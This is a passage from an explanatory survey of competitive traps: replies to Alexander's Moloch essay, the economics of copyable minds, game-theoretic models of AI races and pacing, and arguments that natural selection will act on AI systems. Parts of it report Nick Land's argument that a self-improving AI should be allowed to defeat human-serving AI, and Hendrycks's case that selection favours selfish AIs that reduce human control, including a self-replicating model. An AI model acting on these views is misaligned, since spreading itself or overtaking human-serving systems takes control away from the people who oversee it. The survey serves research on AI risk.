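*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, the early reply that calls Alexander too gloomy, bases its argument on human foresight rather than evolution. People can notice a trap and design a way out, whereas evolution would do nothing about an approaching meteorite. The reply uses Alexander's example of a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm uses one, each earns $700, but a single farm that switches its filter off earns $999.

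The proposed solution is a contract that takes effect only when every owner has signed. A court then fines any farm that pollutes. An owner who refuses to sign gets nothing instead of $700, so nobody can refuse and still enjoy clean water for free. The reply concedes that a stubborn owner might still demand payment for signing.

Kindness alone would not save this lake. An owner who valued each dollar of a neighbour's income at five cents would count the monthly benefit of a filter as $1 + 999 × $0.05, or about $51. That would justify a $50 filter but not a $300 one. A little unselfishness therefore helps most where many people suffer and the remedy is cheap. In the example, the lake is saved mainly because of the court.

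The reply also argues that traps are rarer than Alexander suggests. Real markets are never perfectly competitive, and studies it cites found no race to the bottom in pollution standards, though it acknowledges some evidence of one in labour rules. It does not solve the problems of minds that can copy themselves and a badly designed superintelligence, on which Alexander's forecast about AI depends.

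### Accepting the winners' values

Another defence of competition does not depend on the winners sharing our values. Hanson offers a mild version in a reply to Alexander's essay. He expects evolution to keep changing his descendants' values and considers the likely changes good enough. For example, he would not think it terrible if people came to communicate mainly by text and lost interest in music. He also asks which values Alexander wants to keep fixed, since few people would insist that their descendants like the same clothes they do.

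Hanson cares what his descendants will value, but he does not think the danger justifies gambling on an all-powerful AI. He argues that a single global system might decay, destroy itself or prevent people from settling distant places. In his view, competition between the largest systems has so far been the only robust protection against decay. He would rather test solutions to bad arrangements on a small scale and spread the ones that work.

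Hanson's evidence is that animals with brains have competed for at least half a billion years and that their lives seem, on average, to have been worth living. Bostrom's warning that past success may have been luck applies here, and it is far from obvious that the average wild animal has had a good life. Hanson also predicts that further competition will lead our descendants to value reproduction directly and abstractly. That would be a much larger change than losing interest in music, and someone could accept the loss of music without accepting this change.

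The philosopher Nick Land, in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, welcomes the process itself. Land writes that the point of analysing capitalism is "to do more of it". He cites Karl Marx as a precedent, because Marx supported free trade in 1848 on the grounds that it was destructive and would hasten revolution. In blog posts, Land argues that relentless culling created everything of value and that whatever escapes culling decays. He believes that an AI devoted to increasing its own intelligence will defeat any AI that serves human purposes, and he does not think humans should try to prevent this.

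Land argues that we have no better guide to what is right than intelligence, so his case is not simply that might makes right. He imagines that someone offers Gandhi a pill that would greatly increase his intelligence but might change his values in ways he cannot foresee. Land thinks refusing it would therefore be self-defeating. People do revise their values as they learn more, and often regard the change as progress. But a critic points out that Gandhi could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out what it would mean to preserve his values.

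More culling would not necessarily preserve the good things that culling produced. An AI could also seek intelligence and resources to serve some other goal, including a human one. Hanson defends competition partly because he thinks it has produced good lives, so evidence of widespread misery would weaken his case. It would not trouble Land in the same way, since he admits that his view offers the world eternal hell.

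## The economics of minds that can be copied

Most of the animals whose lives Hanson considers worth living had barely enough to survive, which is called the Malthusian condition. Most people also lived this way until a few hundred years ago. The English economist Thomas Malthus described the mechanism in 1798. When a farming village has food to spare, more of its children survive. They grow up to work the same fields, where each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before, so food per person falls until deaths match births again. A better plough therefore eventually increases the number of villagers but leaves each of them as poor as before.

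Industrial economies escaped the Malthusian trap because technology began raising output faster than people could multiply. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, calls Malthus's model of biological humans "a colossal failure for centuries", but thinks the model would finally apply if people could copy minds like software.

### One lawyer, many copies

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson imagines that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer before anyone can design human-level AI from scratch. He calls such a model an upload. A human worker takes decades to raise and train, but a copied upload has all the original's skills and can start work at once. The number of workers could therefore grow as fast as factories could build computers to run them.

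Hanson considers an upload who works as a contract lawyer. If she expects a copy to earn enough for a life worth living, she may agree to make one, and an investor might lend the copy the money for its hardware. Even if most uploads refuse, the few who agree can keep making copies until the wage falls to the lowest any of them will accept. By then there are more lawyers than ever, a large fraction of them copies of one person, and many other lawyers have lost their jobs.

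Suppose the wage starts at $50 an hour, each worker costs $2 an hour to run, and the wage is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of workers. With *n* workers for each original one, the wage is $50/√*n* an hour.

| Workers per original worker | Hourly wage | Total wages | Left after running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $50 | $48 |
| 25 | $10 | $250 | $200 |
| 156.25 | $4 | $625 | $312.50 |
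| 625 | $2 | $1,250 | $0 |

Another copy is worth making as long as the wage exceeds $2, so copying stops when the workforce reaches 625 times its original size. That takes about 9.3 doublings, or a little over nine months if the workforce doubles every month. After fewer than five doublings, a human who competes for the same work and needs $10 an hour to live on can no longer earn enough from it.

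Someone who controlled all the copies would stop at about 156 per original worker, where total profit is highest. Competitors would continue to 625, because each considers the wage its next copy would earn but ignores how that copy slightly lowers everyone else's wages. Hanson expects some families of copies to centralise decisions about copying for this reason.

### What the example holds fixed

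The square root comes from a standard formula for output. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) uses a general version of it to study AI that can replace people in every job, so the argument does not depend on uploads. With labour and capital given equal weight, output is *A*√*L*√*K*, where *L* is the number of workers, *K* is the stock of capital such as factories and machines, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is ½*A*√(*K*/*L*).

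The example assumes that capital, technology, land, energy and customers' preferences stay fixed. If capital also grew 625-fold, the wage would still be $50 and copying would continue. Barnett thinks AI workers might multiply faster than capital at first, since the world's computing capacity doubles every few years while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. But those workers could also build factories and do research. Keeping the wage at $50 with capital fixed would require technology to improve by 41 per cent every time the workforce doubled.

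Stronger demand would delay the fall in the wage but wouldn't change where it ends. If customers became willing to pay twice as much at every size of workforce, copying would stop at 2,500 workers per original worker instead of 625, and the wage would still fall to $2. Only demand that kept growing faster than the supply of copies could keep the wage high. Better chips would lower the running cost, while competition for chips and electricity would raise it. At a running cost of $5 and the original level of demand, copying would stop at 100 workers per original worker.

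Land is harder to expand than capital. Suppose labour has a weight of 0.5 in production, capital 0.4 and land 0.1. Even if capital keeps pace with the workforce, each doubling of both cuts the wage by about 7 per cent. The wage reaches $2 after 46 doublings, though technology that improves by about 7 per cent per doubling can prevent the fall. Barnett argues that technology cannot do this forever, because over 30,000 years productivity growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

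Barnett therefore expects wages to hold up for a while and then fall, and puts the chance that human wages drop below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal guesses about wages rather than welfare, which also depends on any other income people have.

### Life as an em

Hanson developed the scenario in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), where he calls uploads "ems", short for emulations. He told Gizmodo that an em's wage would have to cover its hardware, its share of the cost of training its type of worker, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If a million copies share one expensive education, it adds almost nothing to each copy's wage.

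According to the book's summary, ems live in a few hot, crowded cities and spend most of their time working, mainly in virtual reality. Most run much faster than human brains. They are typically at a peak productive age of 50 or more subjective years, and most are temporary copies that end after a short task. The economy might double every few weeks.

Hanson thinks ems could come to regard the end of a short-lived copy much as people regard being too drunk to remember a party. Ems would lose only the experiences since the last copy was made. *If Uploads Come First* predicts that selection will favour this attitude, because minds that fear such an ending will turn down profitable opportunities to copy themselves.

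Hanson argues that such lives could be good, noting that nearly all animals and most past humans also lived near subsistence. Caplan, in a 2016 review on Econlib, thinks this comparison alarms readers instead of reassuring them. Hanson adds that poverty would be less unpleasant for software than for a body. Uploads could relax in any virtual setting, and billions of them, with tiny bodies, could have roomy homes in a single high-rise. Those who copied themselves most would have chosen many poorer copies over one richer self, much as parents choose children over a life of leisure. Hanson also doesn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because leisure that makes workers more productive would survive.

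The choice is weaker evidence than it looks, because investors would select who gets to make it. They would seek out capable minds that value life even when it is hard, and copies of those minds would soon outnumber everyone else. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn that one unusually compliant person could be copied into an enormous exploited underclass whose members all consent. They advise against making minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to have been made.

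Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a darker account of a future with many competing powers. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading guide, covers the book's discussion of short-lived workers who toil constantly and may not be happy or even conscious. The guide also quotes Hanson's concession to readers who study the em world and still want to disown their descendants: "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

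### Copies that act as one

When wages barely cover running costs, a group that is even slightly more productive can outbid its rivals for hardware until they can no longer afford to run. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims would have such a productivity advantage. He calls these groups superorganisms.

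A superorganism could save a worker's mind at its most alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterward, so that no copy would work while tired or bored. Shulman thinks this could make ems several times as productive at tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also try a new teaching method on thousands of copies, keep the best pupils and delete the rest. Copies that cared about their own survival would resist deletion. Frequent deletion would also keep the group's values stable, since no copy would live long enough to change its loyalties.

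The same willingness to die would matter in war. Ordinary people would see a surprise attack as a catastrophe if it destroyed the enemy but retaliation killed 90 per cent of the attackers. A superorganism, however, could replace its lost copies on captured hardware.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that contracts and property rights would provide most of these gains more cheaply. Before it started running, a copy could agree to be shut down once it could no longer pay to keep running. Constant deletion also throws away what copies learn on the job, and a single template that is good at the average task may lose to specialists. Hanson adds that organisms, firms and nations share values less closely the larger they are. He accepts that copies of one trained worker would find it somewhat easier to coordinate, but sees no reason why this would produce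 a group that spans a civilisation.

This reply counts more against giant superorganisms than against small ones. A firm staffed entirely by copies of one person would not need to unite the world to drive ordinary workers out of its market.

Superorganisms could also help end the competition that produced them. Shulman suggests that rival states enforce treaties with joint inspection teams of copies from each side. Regularly resetting the inspectors to an earlier saved state would stop them from carrying military secrets home. Enough such arrangements could together create a singleton, which might protect a liberal constitution or impose a permanent tyranny.

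### Wages after full automation

The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a more hopeful conclusion about wages than Barnett does. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work and that computing power keeps growing. All the work that growth depends on is then automated, though people may keep some jobs in areas such as crafts or hospitality. In the simplest case, output approaches

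*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the available computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replicate all human work, and *A* is the output from each unit. An accountant whom a computer could replace for $30 an hour earns $30. Wages stay above zero because people save computing power that has other uses, but they stop rising with the economy. If *Q* grows from the same size as *H* to 99 times as large, labour's share of income falls from half to 1 per cent without any change in wages.

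Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. A small group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In an efficient economy, moving them there cannot raise total output, so they must already add at least as much where they are. The proof assumes that skill and computing power are the only scarce inputs. If farming in the zone also needs land, its farmers must outbid AI firms that want the same land for data centres.

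Restrepo and Barnett both expect human wages to follow the cost of doing the same work by machine. Their main disagreement is over whether that cost will stay high enough to protect total wages. In Restrepo's model it does, because more computing power always produces proportionally more output. In Barnett's, fixed land eventually reduces what another worker of any kind can add. Restrepo acknowledges this limit but points out that wages and land rents combined would still rise, which would help landowners but not people who have only their labour.

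Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) reply to Restrepo in *Discussion*, calling the benefit to workers "much less assured". They add that minerals may be scarce as well as land. They also question Restrepo's proof because it compares full automation with no AI at all, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. And if AI firms' shareholders gain enough political power, workers may not receive what they add to output.

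Other models differ on which jobs people would keep longest. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that physical work is harder to automate than thinking. In its numerical example, labour's share of income stays near half long after cognitive work is automated, then reaches zero by year 100. If machines can never do the physical work, the share stays above zero. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* suggests another limit to automation, since people value concerts partly because humans perform them.

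As such jobs become fewer, each may become more valuable. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labour income can survive even as automation nears completion if AI makes the remaining human work productive enough or capital per worker grows enough. In one set of simulations in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), wages rise at first because capital becomes more productive, but crowding workers into ever fewer tasks eventually cancels the whole gain. The net effect on wages depends on whether the remaining tasks gain value faster than they disappear.

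Past wage growth is a poor guide to this last stage. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that further automation would raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, even as labour's share of income fell. They attribute 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to that fall. These estimates are good evidence about partial automation, in which people still do work that machines cannot.

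### Living off capital

Falling wages need not make people poor if they own the capital that copies work with. In the copying example, capital earns as much as labour, so capital income also rises, from $50 to $1,250 an hour per original worker. The total income of a person with an average share of the capital would rise from $100 an hour to $1,252, even though the wage had fallen by 96 per cent. The income of a person with no capital would fall from $50 an hour to $2.

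Hanson therefore advises people to diversify their savings and, if possible, exchange part of their future wages for shares in investment funds. He and Caplan agreed, in a conversation Caplan recounted on Econlib, that humans could live well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earned only enough to subsist. But Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that most people might end up idle and living meagrely on their savings if the human population also kept growing.

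Ownership could also become more unequal. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) note that hammers lose value when there are too few workers to use them, so until now the growth of capital has raised the value of labour. Full automation would remove this limit on large fortunes, and they expect the descendants of the most patient investors to own more and more.

Governments could tax these gains and share them. Restrepo suggests a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource whose returns go to everyone. Bond and Kremens (2024), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, also favour a tax-funded basic income if all income ends up going to owners of capital. In 1994 Hanson preferred taxing copies to banning them, though he noted that such a tax would move money from the poor to the relatively rich if each copy is counted separately.

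### When voters and claimants can be copied

A basic income works only if the number of recipients stays manageable. A fund that pays 1,000 people $2,000 a month spends $2 million. If one digital mind qualifies and is copied until its number has doubled twenty times, over a million claimants share the money, and each gets less than $2 a month. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that paying by need wouldn't protect humans either. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the minds would have the stronger claim to it.

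Elections have the same weakness. In a town of 10,000 voters, a candidate's loyal supporter who doubled fourteen times would become 16,384 voters, enough to win that candidate every election. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies might have to share their own vote with them, so all 16,384 would have one vote between them. This removes the reason to copy voters, but the rule becomes harder to justify if the copies lead separate lives for decades.

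Excluding digital minds altogether would conflict with the principle that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Shulman and Bostrom therefore ask what rules people would accept for themselves. If parents could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, societies would probably limit births, perhaps by issuing quotas or requiring parents to deposit enough money for each child's needs. Societies could limit copying in similar ways without treating digital minds as inferior.

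But like Bostrom's tax on rented modules, limits put a country at a disadvantage if it adopts them alone. With a $10 minimum wage, copying in the example would stop at 25 workers per original worker. An otherwise identical country without the rule would reach 625 and produce five times as much. After paying the copies' running costs, it would have almost three times as much left to spend on weapons or anything else. Shulman expects this pressure to make countries abandon their limits unless they can enforce a common rule.

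A common rule would not have to give humans much. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 0.01 per cent of all resources to humans and the rest to digital minds that can turn resources into welfare more efficiently. They think humans might find this at least 90 per cent as good as having everything, because the economy would be so much larger. Making the division last would be harder, since digital minds would vastly outnumber humans. One of their proposals is to create a large majority of contented digital minds that want to preserve the division and will design their successors to want the same.

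## Game-theoretic models of AI races

The two firms in the opening example race because their four scores make speed the better choice for each, whatever the other does. Formal models of AI races derive such scores from assumptions about technology, profit and risk, so they can show when rivals would give up safety for speed.

### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was the starting point for much of this work. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a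 rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the level of enmity between teams, ranging from 0, where a team doesn't care whose AI works, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and all *n* teams choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its own level by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *es*, so the team gains *εes*/*μ*. It also loses *ε*/*n*, because it had a one-in-*n* chance of winning anyway and would now win with a more dangerous AI. Gain and loss balance at

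*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this number exceeds 1. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Hostile teams take less care. Teams take more care when *μ* is high, since differences in skill then matter more than anything they could gain by skimping.

Surprisingly, disaster can become more likely when the teams know more. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the teams choose complete safety if they know neither team's capability. The chance of disaster is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if both capabilities are public.

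A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when that capability is low. When every team's capability is public, close races are the dangerous ones. If the leader has safety level *s* and is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth roughly *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore stops trying to overtake once the leader's safety falls to *s* = Δ/*e*, where the two values are equal. With *e* = 1, a leader that is only 0.1 ahead ends up with a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 per cent risk of disaster.

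Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance of all teams' capabilities, including one's own, was safest in every case, but that making them public was not always the most dangerous. With two teams and both *e* and *μ* at 0.5, the risk is 50 per cent if teams know no capabilities, 78 per cent if each knows only its own, and 67 per cent if all are public.

These results also depend on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck plays a part. A state that is 0.5 ahead might win 62 per cent of the time or 99 per cent, depending on how decisive a small lead is. In this model, public knowledge of the states' positions is safer than private knowledge unless small leads nearly settle the race. States that discover a wide gap between them compete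 less, and this usually outweighs the danger from states that discover they are level. During the development of the atomic bomb, American uncertainty about Germany's progress favoured speed over safety, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.

### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

A firm may join a race even if it expects victory to leave it worse off. Suppose winning safely is worth 8 to a firm, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −10. Whoever wins has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Winning is then worth −1 to the firm on average, and a rival's victory is worth −5. If the firm stays out and the rival wins, it gets −5 on average, but if it enters with an even chance of winning, it gets −3.

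Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that as the number of firms grows, a fixed pool of resources shifts from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a negative expected value. Staying out of the race would not spare a firm from a catastrophe, as Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The model also complicates proposals to restrict computing power. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because firms spend some of them on safety.

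If neither firm in the numerical example raced, both would get 0. They would prefer to stop together, but they keep racing because neither wants to be the only one to stop.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this problem in *Racing to Ruin*, prompted by two AI chief executives' remarks that they would welcome a joint pause. In the model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped cannot restart. The more advanced firm's technology determines the hazard, the rate at which a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the hazard disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

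If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition advances the technology only up to a limit. Once further progress would no longer raise profits faster than it adds danger, a firm can stop, knowing that its rival will see this and stop too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, progress raises a tied firm's profits at a rate of 80 per cent per unit, while the hazard starts at 20 per cent and grows at a rate of 40 per cent. The two rates are equal after ln 4/0.4, or about 3.5, units of progress, and no equilibrium goes further. A firm whose rival had made no progress would stop after about 1.9 units.

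This changes if a firm takes time to notice that its rival has stopped. Until the rival notices, a firm that has stopped loses ground and still faces the danger from the rival's work. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race forever, which makes a disaster certain. If it is short enough, they always stop eventually, but somewhat late, because each wants the other to stop first.

Distrust has a similar effect. If each firm strongly suspects that its rival is a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible, and initial increases in detection speed can make matters worse. Firms lose less by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped, so they become less willing to stop at the outset. Still faster detection restores cooperation, because when one firm stops first, its rival soon responds.

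### Pacing at a safety threshold

In September 2026 the same two economists modelled pacing, a less drastic choice than stopping for good. Pacing means deliberately slowing the most advanced development so that safety work can keep up. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, the highest capability that is safe at the time, rises at a speed *g* below 1. No disaster can happen while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the leader crosses it, both firms face a risk of disaster that may increase with the leader's distance above it. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

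A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a rate *β*. In an example where *α* = 0.3, *β* = 0.2 and time is in years, the threshold moves at half the firms' full speed (*g* = 0.5). If both firms start at the threshold and race at full speed, each firm's profit grows by 30 − 20 = 10 per cent a year. If both pace, moving with the threshold, it grows by 5 per cent. Racing therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth a year but exposes both firms to the hazard.

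To compare the two, let *r* be the rate at which firms discount future profits and *λ* a constant yearly hazard above the threshold. As a multiple of a firm's starting annual profit, racing is worth 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*) and pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)). They are equal when

*λ* = (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) = 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 per cent a year.

The discount rate affects the value of each path but not this benchmark. With *r* at 40 per cent, the values are as follows.

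| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.13 | 2.86 | Only racing |
| 5% | 2.86 | 2.86 | Racing or pacing |
| 10% | 2.50 | 2.86 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | 2.00 | 2.86 | Only pacing |

The benchmark shows which path tied firms would prefer if they could choose together. The equilibrium cutoffs show when a path survives each firm choosing alone, though the lower cutoff is also 5 per cent. Below that level pacing fails, because a firm that races can secure at least the value of joint racing however its rival responds. The hazard is the same as in a joint race, and the rival can be no further ahead than it would be in one.

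The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)*α*, or 15 per cent. If a firm at the threshold has a small lead over a rival that will race no matter what, slowing to half speed means giving up 15 percentage points of growth from its own progress. The firm recovers none of this through *β*, because the rival keeps advancing. But both firms are safe until the rival catches up, so slowing is worthwhile even without cooperation if the hazard is above 15 per cent.

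Between 5 and 15 per cent, both firms prefer pacing but may still race because each expects the other to. They can sustain pacing if both threaten to race forever once either speeds up, much like the careful firms in the repeated game. Pacing also depends on the starting point. If capability is already far above the threshold, a leader may keep racing because safety would take too long to catch up.

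Better safety research widens the scope for cooperation. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall from 5 and 15 per cent to 2 and 6 per cent. Pacing then sacrifices less growth, so a smaller danger justifies it.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder because the threat to race in response works only if rivals can detect cheating. An AI company may use a model internally well before releasing it. Suppose rivals learn about a model only at release, *L* years later. If *g* is the paced rate of progress as a fraction of full speed, a firm that starts racing in secret gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before anyone responds. At *g* = 0.5, a one-year lag gives it a lead of half a year of full-speed progress. Its rival can then race at the same speed but can't close the gap.

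With the numbers above, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about 22 months if the hazard is 10 per cent, but only about three and a half months if it is 6 per cent. Above 15 per cent, they can sustain it with any lag, though joint racing also remains an equilibrium. Firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests advanced AI, track their internal models.

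In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. But each team in that model chooses its precautions only once and cannot respond to what rivals do. In the pacing model, firms keep watching and responding to each other, so seeing more makes promises easier to keep. The pacing model is closer to how AI companies compete, which is a reason to give the older result about ignorance little weight in decisions about monitoring.

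### Where the pressure to race comes from

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the reasons for racing. In the model, three identical labs progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab is better prepared for each new level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to the risks of the systems it already has.

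In the main scenario, the labs spend half their computing power on capability research and complete the transition in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a rule that maximised their joint profits, they would cut that research to 0.06 per cent of computing power. The transition would then take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Gan asks how much danger must fall for a lab to accept one more month of delay. For a racing lab, the required reduction in hazard, added up over the whole transition, is 8.3 per cent per month of delay, a figure made up of three parts.

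- Discounting supplies 0.25, because profits that come a month later are worth slightly less.
- Shared hazard supplies 0.50. A catastrophe would ruin all three labs, but each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, so it demands three times as large a cut.
- The contest supplies 7.5, because a lab that falls behind is less likely to win the commercial prize. A lead of one year multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5.

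Under the common rule, only the 0.25 remains, because no lab's position relative to the others changes when all slow down together, and the rule is based on the whole danger.

The size of the contest part depends largely on Gan's assumption that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. The strength of the contest is then set so that the labs choose to do so. At that speed, another month of delay is worth 8.3 per cent. Discounting and shared hazard explain 0.75 percentage points of this, and the rest is assigned to the contest. The calculation does show that discounting and shared hazard are far too weak by themselves to explain a race this fast.

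How much of the extra catastrophe risk is attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. If labs first had to count all the danger from their own research, the risk would fall to 33 per cent, and then removing the contest would account for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. The two causes multiply each other's effects because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger responds more strongly to every reward for speed.

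| Contest's share of the extra risk | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Removing it second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

One careful lab reduces the risk much less than a rule that all labs follow. If it adopts the 0.06 per cent share alone, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect rivals to slow down in response to one firm's credible commitment. In Gan's model, rivals' response to a small act of restraint depends on the size of the prize, and they may even speed up.

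Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, and its provisions are internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and board oversight. It sets no limit on speed, so in the model each lab gains as much from going faster as it did before the accord.

Audits might still make labs put more effort into safety. If every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. The labs would respond by racing harder, raising capability research to 75 per cent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4 per cent. This comparison leaves out any benefits of the monitoring itself, so it is a case against relying on audits to slow the race but is little guide to their other benefits.

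In the model, publishing every capability finding immediately would also end the contest, because no lab could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish too.

### Known risks, profit and few players

In all these models, the players judge the danger correctly. Real firms disagree about it, and one optimistic firm can be enough to start a race. In the pacing example, a firm that believed the hazard was 3 per cent would race even if the true figure was 10 per cent. The models also assume that players calculate without error. Experiments such as *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) examine this assumption with simplified races.

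The case for slowing down also depends on safety improving in the meantime. The pacing model assumes that the safety threshold keeps rising whatever the firms do. In Gan's model, if safety knowledge stopped growing, extra months would only prolong exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

In the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh, firms care only about profit, so a catastrophe that kills everyone counts the same as one that bankrupts the industry. Owners who also valued their own lives, or other people's, would hold back at lower levels of risk. Governments may have reasons to race other than profit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers for the United States and China: that a rival overtakes them, that the race leads to war, and that humanity loses control of AI. A firm's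 profits reflect the danger of being overtaken but not the danger of war.

Models of AI races between states differ on whether racing is in a state's interest. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that races and wins has an 85 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins avoids it for certain. A safe victory scores 1 and a safe defeat scores 1 − *W*, so *W* is the winner's advantage. Two equal countries that both pause can each expect 1 − *W*/2. If a catastrophe scores 0, a country that races while the other pauses can expect 0.85 if it wins and 1 − *W* if it loses. Both are less than 1 − *W*/2 when *W* is below 0.3, so neither country would gain by racing alone, and a moratorium may suit both. RAND weighs a first mover's advantage against similar dangers and suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. The difference between these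 conclusions depends largely on how much better it is to come first, which cannot be determined from either model.

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms, and Gan's main scenario has three identical labs, with no newcomers. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for stopping under perfect monitoring extends to any number of firms, but every firm must see immediately when any other firm stops. A single developer that the others couldn't observe would violate that requirement.

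## Evolutionary models of selection among AI systems

In the race models, firms choose how fast to go. If selection acts on AI systems themselves, it could lead to a similar result without anyone choosing it, as it did among Alexander's rats. The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes or living things: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others.

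### Whether AI systems evolve

The AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions for natural selection. He expects companies and armies to adapt systems to different purposes. Developers reuse designs, data and training methods, so traits carry over even when they train a new model from scratch. The systems that seem most useful will gain users, and other developers will copy them.

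*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues instead that modern AI lacks heritable variation, because a single trained model does not produce varied offspring on its own. But developers and users supply plenty of variation, and *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that copies itself with differences that later copies inherit, which meets the conditions of variation and inheritance. Selection was harder to show because the model already copied itself so well that it had little room to improve.

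Hendrycks also argues that competition will influence which AIs survive more than human intentions do. He adds that selection tends to produce selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads a system at others' expense, with or without intent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build a more intelligent successor that they understand less well, because this reduces human control.

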